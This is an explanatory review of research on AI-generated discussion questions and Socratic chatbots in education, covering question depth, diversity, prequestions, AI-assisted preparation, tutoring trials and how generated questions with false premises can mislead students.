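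A question can also get a high label by packing several tasks into one sentence, such as "Describe Snow's map, compare his theory with the bad-air theory and evaluate his importance for public health today." This looks rigorous, but many students will choose the part they can answer without the reading, which is probably the last one. Two students may then answer different parts and have no reason to respond to each other. A rater who goes by the highest verb will still label the whole question "evaluate". Trust and colleagues followed a similar rule when an activity offered several options, so even their low figures may be slightly too high.

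Questions that only sound deep are hardest to spot when the answer is in the source, as with the one about what led Snow to suspect the pump. Starting that question with "Analyze" doesn't make it deep if the textbook lists his reasons. The raters in Wang and colleagues' study couldn't have caught this problem, because they saw only the new question, the example and a list of topics.

Generated questions may be especially prone to this because models often write them directly from the reading. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) found that, in one course, ChatGPT's multiple-choice questions resembled the textbook more closely than the instructor's did, with average similarity scores of 0.21 for ChatGPT and 0.14 for the instructor. Similar wording doesn't prove that the textbook states the answer, and the result may not hold for discussion questions, but it is a reason to check generated questions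 against the reading.

Labels can also understate a question's depth. A program that classifies questions by their verbs might treat the question about whether the officials had enough evidence as simple recall, because it contains no verb from the usual lists.

Some questions sound thoughtful because they would fit almost anything. Tan and colleagues trained two small models on teachers' comments about student essays, and the models began to repeat stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" A teacher can usefully ask that after noticing a particular gap in an argument, but when it appears under every other paragraph, it is just a habit.

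### The same question fifty times

Repetition becomes obvious only in larger batches, so a teacher who generates five questions may not notice it. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, had the open model Qwen3-235B write sets of 50 programming tasks for beginners. Using software that measures how similar texts are in meaning, they estimated that a set contained only about 8 distinct usable tasks. The estimate rose to about 12 when the prompt told the model to brainstorm unusual ideas about the theme before considering the programming concept. Experts who sorted tasks by hand found a similar difference, with roughly 16 groups for the brainstorming prompt and 9 for an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

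Questions can vary on the surface without requiring more kinds of thinking. In *EduAgentQG* (2025), GPT-4o-mini responded to ordinary requests for questions about inequalities mostly by changing the numbers and symbols, so students still had to solve one inequality and pick the right interval. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. With two requests designed to produce variety, Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems became about as varied in meaning as the human ones, as measured by the software. But across the models, computation still made up 64% of the problems, and the shares for analyzing and connecting hardly changed.

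Even higher-order tasks can follow a template. Gemini's civics plans contained 57 activities at the "create" level, and 15 of them told students to invent a hypothetical scenario and analyze the day's topic. Each could be a decent activity, and a label-based count includes all 15 in full. But students who did this activity every week would soon learn to produce an acceptable scenario without thinking much about the topic.

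These studies measured exercises and lesson activities, so it is still unknown how much discussion questions repeat. Repetition probably matters less when two schools use the same question than when one class keeps getting the same type. A teacher can check for this by reading a month's questions together and seeing whether the same answer, with the names changed, would work for most of them.

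## Do students learn more from questions a model has written?

People seem to learn more from a text if they first try to answer generated questions about it, and human-written questions don't seem to work any better. The adults tested answered alone and took a test a few minutes later. Hardly anyone has tested whether generated questions lead to better discussions than questions teachers write. The closest studies looked at AI help with preparing for a discussion and at short challenges that appear next to AI output.

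### Guessing before reading

Students answer prequestions before they read the text, and they nearly always get them wrong. Guessing may still make them curious or more attentive, and they may then think harder about the right answer when they reach it. Few teachers use prequestions, partly because most practice questions assume that students have already studied the material.

A language model can write new questions in seconds. *Using ChatGPT-Generated Prequestions to Improve Memory and Text Comprehension* (Pan, Schweppe and colleagues, 2025) reported four experiments on whether such questions help readers. The participants were adults aged 21 to 45 from a recruitment website, and none had prior knowledge of vehicle brakes. They all read the same 675-word encyclopedia passage on the subject.

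In the first experiment, half of the 90 participants tried to answer two questions from GPT-3.5 before reading the passage, such as "What distinguishes hydraulic brakes from mechanical brakes in automobiles?" They earned about 6% of the available points. The other half only read the passage. After five minutes of an unrelated task, everyone answered the two generated questions and two human-written ones that were new to both groups.

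The researchers report differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. On the generated questions, people who had already tried them scored much higher than those who only read (*d* = 1.12). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the first group would have beaten about 87% of the second. The advantage was smaller on the new questions (*d* = 0.78), but it shows that the participants had learned more than the answers to two questions.

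| Experiment | Adults | Model | Comparison | Advantage of generated prequestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | GPT-3.5 | Reading alone | *d* = 1.12 on the same questions, 0.78 on new ones |
| 2 | 128 | GPT-3.5 | Human-written prequestions | No significant difference (*d* of 0.10 or less) |
| 3 | 153 | GPT-3.5 | Studying an outline | *d* of about 1 or more on every type of question |
| 4 | 157 | GPT-4o | Studying a simpler outline | *d* of 0.34 or more on every type of question |

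Some of the benefit in the first experiment may have come from extra reading time. The researchers told the group with questions to keep reading until they had found the answers, and that group spent an average of 7.2 minutes on the passage, compared with 5.6 minutes for the group that only read.

The third and fourth experiments removed this problem. Everyone had 160 seconds to prepare and six minutes to read. Two groups spent the preparation time on two generated questions, while another group studied an outline written by ChatGPT. Both question groups beat the outline group on every type of test question, including human-written questions that nobody had seen. The advantage was smaller in the fourth experiment, which used only questions that asked for comparisons. Its weakest result (*d* = 0.34) was significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for a difference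 in only one direction.

The questions may also have helped more than the outlines because they resembled the test. The college students in the study Agarwal described likewise did best when their practice matched the test.

The second experiment is the most useful for a teacher deciding whether to write prequestions by hand. Before reading, 64 people tried GPT-3.5's questions and 64 tried questions from an earlier study by other researchers. The two groups' final scores were about the same, both on the questions they had practiced and on new ones. The data fitted "no difference" at least 4.5 times better than they fitted a difference.

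But this experiment compared only eight questions, four of each kind. It gives good evidence that those eight worked about equally well, but much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's questions in general, because having many participants doesn't make up for testing so few questions.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, since the test came a few minutes after the reading. Teachers can't exclude distracted students, but the researchers excluded people who switched to other browser tabs, which removed 17% of the participants in the first experiment and 24% in the second.

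### How much did the request matter?

For the first two experiments, Pan and colleagues kept revising their request to ChatGPT until it consistently produced questions that were clear, fit the passage and drew on several pieces of information from it. GPT-3.5 tended to write long questions, pack several into one sentence and mention "the passage" as if students had already read it. The final request prohibited all of this and limited each question to 15 words.

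Experts had, in effect, chosen the kind of question participants saw, so a teacher who accepts whatever the software returns may not get the same benefit.

The later experiments, however, suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on such a careful request. In the third, one group received questions generated with the simple request "Can you create a series of 2 questions from a passage?" This group did somewhat better on the new human-written questions than the group whose questions came from the refined request (*d* = 0.45), although the evidence was weak. In the fourth experiment, the two groups did about equally well on those questions. The researchers did have to rewrite one question from the simple request that referred to the passage.

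A higher Bloom level didn't clearly help either. In the third experiment, the simple request produced questions at the "remember" and "understand" levels, while the refined request produced mostly "apply" questions. The experiment used too few questions to be strong evidence against higher levels, but it is another reason not to choose prequestions by their Bloom level.

### Why a good prequestion can be a poor discussion question

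A prequestion needs an answer that students can find. Pan and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Hausman and Rhodes in which factual prequestions, answered word for word in the text, worked better than conceptual ones that required an inference. Students may have had trouble finding the answers to the conceptual questions. In 2019, St. Hilaire and colleagues found that prequestions joining several ideas worked better than those about a single detail. A good prequestion therefore seems to be one that connects several parts of a text and has a clear answer.

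That lack of doubt is bad for discussion. The question about hydraulic and mechanical brakes gives students something to look for as they read, but afterwards everyone who read carefully has the same answer. "Did the officials have enough evidence to remove the handle?" has the opposite problem. A student could guess the answer before reading about John Snow, but no sentence in the text would show whether the guess was right.

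Some questions might serve both purposes reasonably well. One human-written prequestion asked whether air brakes are more similar to mechanical or hydraulic brakes, and why. The passage supplies the facts, but students have to decide which similarities matter.

A teacher could also use a generated prequestion before the reading and a more open question in class. The prequestion might help more students arrive with the facts they need for an argument. This plan is sensible, but the experiments didn't test it, since they included no discussion about brakes.

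### Preparing for a discussion with AI

AI might also improve a discussion by helping students prepare, even if a person writes the questions. In a 2026 dissertation at North Carolina State University, *Is AI the End of Critical Thinking?*, Bounajim tested this with 168 undergraduates who prepared for a hypothetical class discussion of "Moral Luck", the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay on why people judge each other for things outside their control. For example, a careless driver who hits a child gets more blame than an equally careless driver who happens not to.

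One group had only the essay. Another also had an analysis that GPT-4 had written in advance, and a third group could use a GPT-4o mini chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated their confidence, took a multiple-choice test and wrote answers to the same three discussion questions.

| Preparation | Students | Discussion questions (out of 9) | Multiple choice (out of 15) | Confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
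| Essay alone | 54 | 5.04 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
| Essay and AI analysis | 56 | 6.11 | 8.55 | 4.56 |
| Essay and chatbot | 58 | 5.91 | 8.64 | 4.86 |

Students with the analysis scored about one point higher on the discussion questions than students with the essay alone (*d* of roughly 0.5). The chatbot group also scored higher than the essay-only group on those questions, but the difference was not statistically significant, nor were the differences in multiple-choice scores. The chatbot group was significantly more confident than the essay-only group, which is a little worrying because its answers weren't clearly better.

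This experiment tested AI preparation, not generated questions. The analysis explained all four of Nagel's types of luck and gave examples of some, so it probably helped directly with one of the three discussion questions, which asked students to invent a scenario for one of the types. The students wrote their answers alone, without holding a discussion, and a single rater scored them.

How students used the chatbot may have mattered more than whether they had it. Of the 57 students whose messages Bounajim classified, 28 asked only for general summaries and explanations. They averaged 5.18 on the discussion questions, barely above the group with only the essay. Another 21 asked about particular ideas or the coming discussion and averaged 6.57, and the eight who offered their own interpretations averaged 6.50. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked better questions may have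 been more interested in the essay. After preparing, the chatbot group also saw the analysis for a median of 51 seconds, so the comparison between the chatbot and the analysis doesn't fully separate their effects.

### Challenges that appear beside AI output

If everyone prepares with the same AI analysis, their ideas may become more alike. Researchers have found less variety in stories, brainstorming and other work done with AI. One proposed remedy is the "provocation", a short challenge shown beside an AI suggestion that points out a weakness or an alternative. Like a good discussion question, it should make people reconsider an easy answer, but they usually read it alone.

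Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested provocations with 24 spreadsheet users, nearly all experienced. Participants shortlisted either charities for grants or movies for a family evening, using criteria that an AI suggested. Half also saw a provocation beside each suggestion, such as a warning that a criterion might exclude grants that help children indirectly.

The shortlists varied more among people who saw provocations. For charities, the median similarity between lists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them, where 1 means identical lists. For movies, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without them. But only six people did each version of each task, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Overall scores on two questionnaires about reflection didn't differ significantly either. On one item, people who saw provocations agreed less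 strongly that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong. They may have assumed that, with the provocations, they didn't need to check for themselves.

What participants said as they worked was more encouraging. One realized that judging charities by past performance could be unfair to a new charity, which might not have had time to build a track record. The researchers drew such examples only from people who saw provocations, so the examples show that a provocation can make someone think but not how often it does. Another participant expected to ignore any provocation without a clear next step, just as they ignored other warning text.

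von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, argue that challenges should be specific to the subject. Their art chatbot, for example, might ask whether someone's interpretation of a painting changes once they know that it dates from a time of revolution. That sounds better than a bare "Why?", but the researchers didn't compare the two. They relied on observations and comments from about a dozen users of each of two tools. Some experts found the challenges condescending, while some beginners gave them too much authority. A teacher may well have both kinds of student in one class.

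General questions can help too. Drosos and colleagues describe earlier work by Salomon in which a computer periodically asked readers questions such as "what kind of image have I created from the text?" The readers' comprehension improved, and the improvement lasted. These questions could fit almost any text because they asked readers to check their own understanding, which most class discussion questions don't do.

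Other ways of making people pause have weaker support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several interventions meant to stop people from accepting an AI's plan too quickly. Participants who received no intervention reported the least effect on their critical thinking, and ratings were similar across the interventions. These ratings were self-reported and can differ considerably from how well people thought.

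Phrasing a point as a question may itself be useful. According to Drosos and colleagues, a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues found that people judged logic better when an AI presented its explanation as a question instead of a statement. Suppose a student argues that removing the pump handle ended the cholera outbreak because deaths fell afterwards. An AI could state that deaths were already falling, or it could ask, "What would you expect to see if deaths had already been falling?" The question leaves the student some of the reasoning to do. But it still leads to a particular answer, so the study offers only limited support for open discussion questions.

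### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have compared discussion questions written by a model with ones written by teachers in a real class or forum. Ranking questions on paper can't replace such a trial, because it doesn't show what students do with them. Trials of Socratic chatbots can't replace it either, because each student usually gets different questions and has no classmates to reply to.

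*LLMs in the Classroom* comes close to testing this in one respect, because it studied students in a real course. They were randomly given quiz and exam questions written by either the instructor or ChatGPT, and scored 83% on the instructor's questions but 74% on ChatGPT's. The instructor had checked every ChatGPT question before students saw it. ChatGPT's questions may have been harder or less clear, but the scores don't show that students learned less from them. The questions were also used only as test items, and students didn't discuss them.

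*Designing Human-GenAI Interaction for cMOOC Discussion Facilitation* (Xiao, 2026) studied the forum of a five-week online course with 606 learners. An AI drafted replies to learners' posts, and a person reviewed each reply before it appeared. Threads with AI replies showed slightly more signs of social connection than threads without them, but no overall improvement in the depth of thinking. Learners who exchanged messages with the AI showed more signs of combining ideas and developing solutions than others in the same threads, but those who exchanged messages may have been more engaged to begin with. The study had no teacher-written replies for comparison.

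A large online course would be a good place for the missing trial. Researchers could divide students at random into discussion groups of five, all with the same weekly reading. Some groups would get a teacher's question, some a generated question as the model wrote it, and others a generated question that a teacher had chosen and edited. Groups would switch between the three kinds during the term. Comparing the edited and unedited questions would show how much of any benefit comes from the teacher.

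The trial would need dozens of questions of each kind, from several teachers, to avoid the problem with the eight brake questions. Neither the students nor the people scoring the discussions should know who wrote which question. Hiding this would be harder in a live class, because teachers would recognize their own questions and might follow them up with more enthusiasm. Using a colleague's questions would help.

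Counting posts would be a poor measure of success, since Murphy and colleagues found that more talk doesn't necessarily bring more understanding. A better measure would be how often students respond to each other's reasons and use evidence from the reading. A week later, each student could work alone to answer new questions about the text.

The trial would also need more students than an experiment on people working separately. Pan and colleagues calculated that 128 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium difference (*d* = 0.5) between two groups. Students who discuss a text together influence each other, so five students in one group provide less information than five working alone. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the group size and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between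 groups.

If *ρ* were 0.2, a study using groups of five would need 1.8 times as many students (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 230. Detecting a small difference (*d* = 0.2) would take about 1,400 students. A small difference seems more likely, because a teacher and a model will often write similar questions about the same reading. Researchers would need fewer students if each group discussed both kinds of question, because they could then compare each group with itself.

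The researchers should also record how many generated questions the teachers rejected and how long they spent choosing and editing questions. If a teacher has to read thirty generated questions to find a good one, writing one might be quicker.

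## Does it help when a chatbot asks the questions?

Students usually write more to a chatbot that asks them questions than to one that gives them answers, but they don't reliably learn more. Some trials found clear gains, several found no difference, and in one, students learned more from the chatbot that simply answered. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things and tested learning in different ways.

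### A question that follows the student's answer

A chatbot can use uptake because it writes each question after the student has replied. For example, a student might write that Creon was right to forbid the burial because a city that has just survived a war needs firm laws. The chatbot could then ask, "How does leaving Polyneices unburied make the city safer?" A teacher could ask the same question, but can respond this way to only one student at a time.

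A student who answers a chatbot's questions alone misses the discussion with classmates. The chatbot can present the opposing argument, but the student knows that nobody in the room holds it, and classmates who might have learned from the exchange never see it. When several students share one chatbot, they have to agree on a reply, so its question works more like an ordinary discussion question. But nearly all the research concerns students working alone. Teachers also rarely see the questions before students do, which matters because misleading questions from chatbots have given people false memories.

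### More writing, similar scores

People who say that a questioning chatbot "works" may mean that it improves engagement, felt learning, or measured learning. Engagement is what students do with the chatbot, and researchers often measure it by how much students write. Felt learning is how much students think they have learned. Measured learning is how well they do on a test, preferably one taken without the chatbot.

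In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi randomly assigned 122 students aged 14 to 18 to do school exercises with either a Socratic chatbot or one that answered directly. The European Commission's account of the study, EU Policy Lab's *When AI meets the classroom* (2025), gives the ages as 14 to 16 and the two schools' locations as Brussels and Seville.

Students were significantly more engaged with the Socratic chatbot, but their test scores were not significantly higher, and a larger share of students found it less helpful. A study of this size could easily miss a small benefit. But the answer-giving chatbot wasn't a demanding comparison, since students in general struggled to apply what they had practiced to new situations once they no longer had the AI.

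The same paper reports that step-by-step explanations made students more accurate. That result comes from a separate task without Socratic questioning, in which students estimated the value of coins in a jar.

*Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (Su, Zhang and Feng, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 48 students in Hong Kong, aged 11 to 14. They worked on science problems, such as whether a tank of water would overflow after someone dropped in a diamond. Each student used Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, once with Socratic instructions and once without. Students interacted more, and in more varied ways, with the Socratic version, but their solutions were not significantly better. They wrote those solutions with the chatbot's help, so the study doesn't show what they could do alone.

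The higher engagement in Hong Kong is also less impressive than it seems. Su and colleagues counted students' replies to the chatbot's questions as interactions, with separate categories for recalling a fact and following a step. By that measure, a chatbot that keeps asking questions will almost automatically produce high engagement.

Students can also report more thinking or engagement without producing better work or learning more. In a study of 65 students who were learning to write research questions, Degen (2026) found that a Socratic tutor led students to report more reflection and independent thinking, but their questions were not detectably better than the comparison group's. Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that adapted its explanations to users' brain signals but did not question them. It raised both measured and reported engagement among 24 people without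 improving short-term learning.

Students who engage more tend to score higher. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of AI tutoring in science for the GCSE, the exam that English students take at about 16. Each additional question a student answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. The researchers warn that this doesn't show cause, because motivated students probably both answer more questions and learn more.

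### Why a trial of scientific argument found gains

*Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms*, a randomized trial with 90 tenth-graders, reported a much more favorable result. It used argument-driven inquiry, in which students investigate a scientific question and defend a claim with their evidence. One group did this with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which guides users instead of simply answering. A second group did it without AI, and a third was the control.

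| | Blasco and Charisi | *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | School exercises, including problem-solving and writing | Scientific inquiry and argument |
| Comparison | A chatbot that answered directly | The same inquiry without AI, and a control group |
| Engagement | Higher | Higher |
| Students' views | More found the chatbot less helpful | More confidence in their own ability |
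| Measured learning | No significant difference | Larger gains in argumentation and critical thinking |

The comparison groups probably explain most of the difference. Blasco and Charisi compared questions with answers, while the argumentation trial compared a lesson with a chatbot to a lesson without one. In that trial, a chatbot that gave blunt feedback on students' arguments might have helped just as much. A fourth group, with the same inquiry and an ordinary version of ChatGPT, would have shown how much the questioning mattered.

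The tests may also have affected the results, because answering "What is your evidence for that?" is better practice for a test of argumentation than for a mathematics exercise. The inquiry also gave students a claim to defend, so the chatbot could ask useful questions about it.

The University of Copenhagen's *AI tool built for learners supports learning better than ChatGPT* (2025) describes an experiment in which 175 university students used ChatTutor, ChatGPT, or no AI. ChatTutor is a chatbot that asks students to explain ideas and follows up on gaps in their answers. Students who used it learned more than both other groups and enjoyed the work more. The researchers repeated the experiment with 234 high school students and again found more learning with ChatTutor.

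This is better evidence for questioning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the questions either. ChatTutor also worked out which parts of a student's answer were right or wrong, and instructors had written its main questions. The researchers designed the tool with the company that makes it. The arrangement is still appealing for a teacher, because a person chooses what students should think about and the software responds to thirty different answers.

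### Learning facts and working things out

Direct answers did better in *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, by Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes. Fifty people watched a video about nuclear safety procedures, took a test, worked through questions with one of three systems and immediately took another test. The first was an unrestricted chatbot. The second, the "Socratic" one, gave hints but never the final answer. The third had no conversation and adjusted the difficulty of its questions based on signals from a headband that measured brain activity.

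People with the unrestricted chatbot improved more than people with either of the other systems (*d* above 0.80), although the headband system produced the highest engagement. Most people with the unrestricted chatbot just asked it for the answers. Those who received hints tried at first to reason their way through, but gradually stopped trying.

Clin Deffarges and colleagues argue that the unrestricted chatbot did better because the test was immediate, and note that the test questions were mostly factual. They may be right, but without a later test they can't show that the hint group would have caught up. People who have given up on the hints don't get much practice in reasoning.

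*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found that hints did much better. The 85 participants, most of them students, each used one of four chatbots running on Llama 4 Maverick. One was an ordinary chatbot, another asked people to explain its answers in their own words, a third raised counterarguments, and the fourth led them through a problem in small steps. Everyone had to learn an academic concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle.

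People who used the step-by-step chatbot understood the puzzle much better than people who used the ordinary one (*d* = 1.14). The four groups' scores on the concept didn't differ significantly. Guidance therefore seems to have helped most when people had to work something out. A teacher who wants students to know an emergency procedure should probably let the chatbot tell them what it is. Discussion is more like the puzzle, although the puzzle has one right answer and a good discussion question has several.

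The study also suggests that people can think they understand more than they do. People with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but averaged only 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded it. People who had to explain the answers back, which is a quick way to discover what you don't understand, felt slightly less sure (4.32) and scored somewhat higher (2.36).

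However, the ordinary chatbot was at a disadvantage. It gave long, complete answers, while the other three gave brief ones and also offered summaries and quizzes. Any of these differences could have affected the scores. Eleftheriou and colleagues also tested people only right after each task.

### Students may need time to get used to it

Most of these experiments lasted a lesson or less, which may be too short to judge a method that students find irritating at first. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) followed 66 graduate students through three robotics labs over six weeks. They compared a Socratic tutor with one that made students improve vague requests before it would answer them. Both tutors ran on GPT-5.

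In the first lab, students with the Socratic tutor did worse on the programming tasks than the other group and learned about the same amount. By the third lab, they did equally well on the tasks and improved more from the pre-lab test to the post-lab test. They started that lab about 0.5 standard deviations behind the other group (a standard deviation is the typical spread in scores) and finished about 0.2 ahead. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because a group that happens to do badly on one test tends to score closer to the average on the next.

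Yet these students, who improved more, rated their tutor as less helpful for learning than the other group rated theirs. A teacher who chose between the two tutors from a student survey would probably have picked the less effective one. People misjudged their learning in the previous study too, where those who used the ordinary chatbot felt they understood more than they did.

Afterwards, students could use an unrestricted chatbot for a three-week project. Among those who did, 13 students from the Socratic group mainly asked for explanations, compared with four from the other group. Project teams with more students who mainly asked for explanations did better in an oral exam than teams with more who mainly asked for help with errors. Only volunteers used the chatbot, so this is weaker evidence than the random comparison, but it suggests that students may pick up the habit of asking better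 questions themselves.

### Results from whole courses

The largest trial found that AI improved exam results without any visible change in engagement. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design their own AI tools and randomly assigned classes to start using them at once or a term later. The study covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers compared students and 0.26 when they compared classes.

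Attendance, homework completion and similar measures of engagement didn't detectably change, and neither did students' course ratings. This is the reverse of Blasco and Charisi's result, but the two studies defined engagement differently, and students can write a lot to a chatbot without attending more lectures.

Nineteen classes had coaches that used some form of Socratic questioning, while others had practice tutors, simulations or role plays. Most combined several of these, and Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which ones helped. One instructor couldn't get the chatbot to hold back and reported that it "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions," which would be a problem if the class was supposed to discuss those questions the next day.

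*Socratic Mind* (Lee, Hung and colleagues, 2025), a study of one online computing course, comes closer to testing questioning itself. In the tool of the same name, an instructor sets the opening questions and the AI asks follow-ups until a student's explanation is clear enough. The researchers randomly assigned 579 students to one of two course units for an optional assignment worth three points of extra credit.

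Students who used the tool reported high engagement and felt they had learned from it. Their quiz scores also rose significantly compared with those of students who had not used it, especially among students who had been doing less well. The three measures were therefore consistent, which is unusual in this research.

But the final analysis covered only 171 students, 81 with one unit and 90 with the other. Of the rest, 147 never tried the assignment, 89 handed it in late, 122 didn't finish the survey, and 50 are unexplained. The results therefore describe students who complete optional work. The assignment also gave them nine or eleven extra questions on the unit, so an ordinary worksheet might have raised their quiz scores too. The Socratic Mind website calls the study a proof of concept, which seems about right.

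### When students don't answer

Students often ignore a chatbot's questions in everyday use. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, studied logs from three computer science courses at Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. In these courses, 589 users started 12,060 conversations with a GPT-4 course assistant. The assistant could end a reply with a follow-up question but did so in only about 11% of the conversations the researchers sampled.

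To see whether students answered, from each course they took 100 conversations that contained such a question. Students answered about 35% of the questions overall, with about 46% answered in the introductory course and about 30% in the two more advanced courses.

This isn't very surprising. More than half of all conversations took place in the assistant's homework mode, and a student who has just fixed a program has little reason to stay and answer a question about it. When a teacher asks a class a question, somebody usually answers because the silence becomes awkward, but a student can close a chat window without any awkwardness. Some students may also have thought about a question without typing a reply, which wouldn't appear in the logs.

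The follow-up questions were mostly at the "apply" level, no higher than the students' original questions, and the students' next questions were hardly any deeper. These results are discouraging, but they are weak evidence about learning. Liu and colleagues labeled questions by Bloom level and gave no tests, and a student could have learned a good deal from answering a follow-up question and then asked something simple. They also had no comparison group whose assistant never asked follow-up questions.

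The researchers are current or former employees of HiTA AI, a company with ties to the assistant. Those ties would be more worrying if the results had been favorable. Newer models may well ask better questions than GPT-4 did, but they would still have to ask them when students have time to answer.

Participants also skipped questions in a controlled experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues. The chatbot that raised counterarguments offered about 2.5 short quizzes per task, and people answered an average of only about 0.8. They reported little frustration, perhaps because they could skip the rest. Forcing them to answer might have taught them more or just annoyed them.

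A trial in five British secondary schools dealt with this problem by having a human tutor decide when to stop the questioning. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi had an AI model draft Socratic messages to students who had made a mistake in mathematics. The tutor approved, edited or replaced each message before the student saw it. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, received this AI-drafted help, ordinary human tutoring or a written hint.

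Students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after help from the supervised AI, compared with 60.7% after human tutoring and 56.2% after a hint. The AI's advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. No group used an AI that gave direct answers, so the trial can't separate the effect of the questioning from that of the rest of the tutoring.

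The tutors sent about three-quarters of the AI's drafts unchanged. They praised its questions, and some said they had learned new ways of teaching from them. Their most common reason for editing a draft, behind 44% of edits, was to keep the pace of the conversation from exasperating a student, often because the draft asked more about an answer the student had already got right. One tutor summed up the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" The trial doesn't show how the students would have done without tutors to step in.

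## How can a generated question mislead students?

The tutors in the British trial could stop a faulty question before a student saw it. A teacher in a hurry may miss the fault, and students may then answer the question without noticing anything wrong. The table shows four faults that mislead in different ways, each illustrated by a question about the cholera outbreak.

| Fault | Example | What goes wrong |
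|---|---|---|
| False presupposition | Why did removing the pump handle end the outbreak? | Students explain something that may never have happened |
| Leading question that lists its own answers | How did the map, the deaths near the pump and the healthy brewery workers persuade Snow? | Students repeat the list |
| One-sided framing | How does the outbreak show that governments need strong powers over public health? | Students who disagree have nowhere to say so |
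| No sensible answer | How did the spread of cholera in Soho contribute to the disease's spread there? | Students write something that sounds like an answer |

A false presupposition is usually the easiest of these problems to prove, because a teacher can look up what happened. One-sided framing is harder, since every word in the question may be accurate.

### What ChatGPT asked in 2023

Matthew Kay, a Philadelphia teacher who writes books about class discussion, asked ChatGPT dozens of times for discussion questions on difficult books and events. In ASCD's *Can AI Lead a Classroom Discussion?* (2023), he reports that it was surprisingly good at connecting a book to its cultural context, but that he kept seeing the same faults. His examples still show how each fault works, although he didn't count them and current models are far stronger.

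One request concerned the first chapter of *Born a Crime*, the comedian Trevor Noah's memoir of growing up in South Africa. ChatGPT generated a question about "the story about the DJ named Hitler in Chapter 1" and what it reveals about names and pop culture. Kay objected that the story comes near the end of the book and has nothing to do with pop culture, but he missed a third mistake, which is that Hitler is a dancer in the book and Noah is the DJ.

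Something similar happened with Donald Trump's speech at the Ellipse in Washington on January 6, 2021. After several requests for questions about specific quotations, ChatGPT quoted Trump telling people that they were loved and "very special", and asked what effect this had on the audience. Kay criticized the question as bland. It also has a false presupposition, because the line isn't from the speech. Trump said it to a very different audience, in a video he released later that afternoon, after the crowd had broken into the Capitol.

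Kay missed two false premises even though he was looking for faults. A student who is trying to finish the homework is much less likely to notice them.

### The *Lord of the Flies* question, step by step

In William Golding's novel *Lord of the Flies*, British schoolboys stranded on an island without adults gradually become violent. When Kay requested questions about the first chapter, ChatGPT generated an instruction for students to analyze the boys' "gradual descent into savagery in Chapter 1," followed by the question "What factors contribute to the breakdown of social norms?"

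The first sentence presents the boys' descent into savagery in Chapter 1 as something everyone already knows, though neither sentence states that it happens. Similarly, "the breakdown" presents the collapse of social norms as known, and "factors" implies that it had several causes. Students only have to decide what those causes were.

A student has good reasons to accept the question's premise. It is true of the novel as a whole, and many students have heard what happens before they open the book. The chapter also has material for an answer. The boys laugh at Piggy's nickname, Jack bullies his choir, and near the end he slams his knife into a tree. A student can use these details to write a tidy paragraph about cruelty, ambition and the absence of adults. A teacher who hasn't reread the chapter might give it a good mark.

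A careful reader would object that the social norms are still working. Kay points out that the boys cling to habits such as voting. Jack wants to be chief but accepts losing the election, and he can't bring himself to kill a trapped piglet. The knife in the tree foreshadows a breakdown, but the question presents that breakdown as having already happened. Students who accept this miss the contrast that makes the later chapters shocking.

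The mistake probably arose because essays on *Lord of the Flies* often mention savagery, even though the word doesn't fit this chapter. "What stops Jack from killing the piglet?" would have been a better question because its presupposition, that something stops him, is true.

### Why people answer anyway

Psychologists have studied a similar mistake since 1981, using the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, even if they know the ark was Noah's.

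In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of which contained an error of this kind. The instructions warned that some questions might be unanswerable, and every question included "can't say" as an option. The students still answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. Some may not have known the relevant facts, since a separate group of students could supply only about 70% of those facts. But offering money for correct answers in later experiments reduced the students' mistakes only slightly, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

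One theory is that people compare only parts of a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it matches. On this theory, people mistakenly accept Moses in place of Noah because both are major figures in the Bible. The illusion disappeared when researchers replaced Moses with Nixon. A nearly correct premise, such as one about savagery in *Lord of the Flies*, would therefore be the most likely to mislead students.

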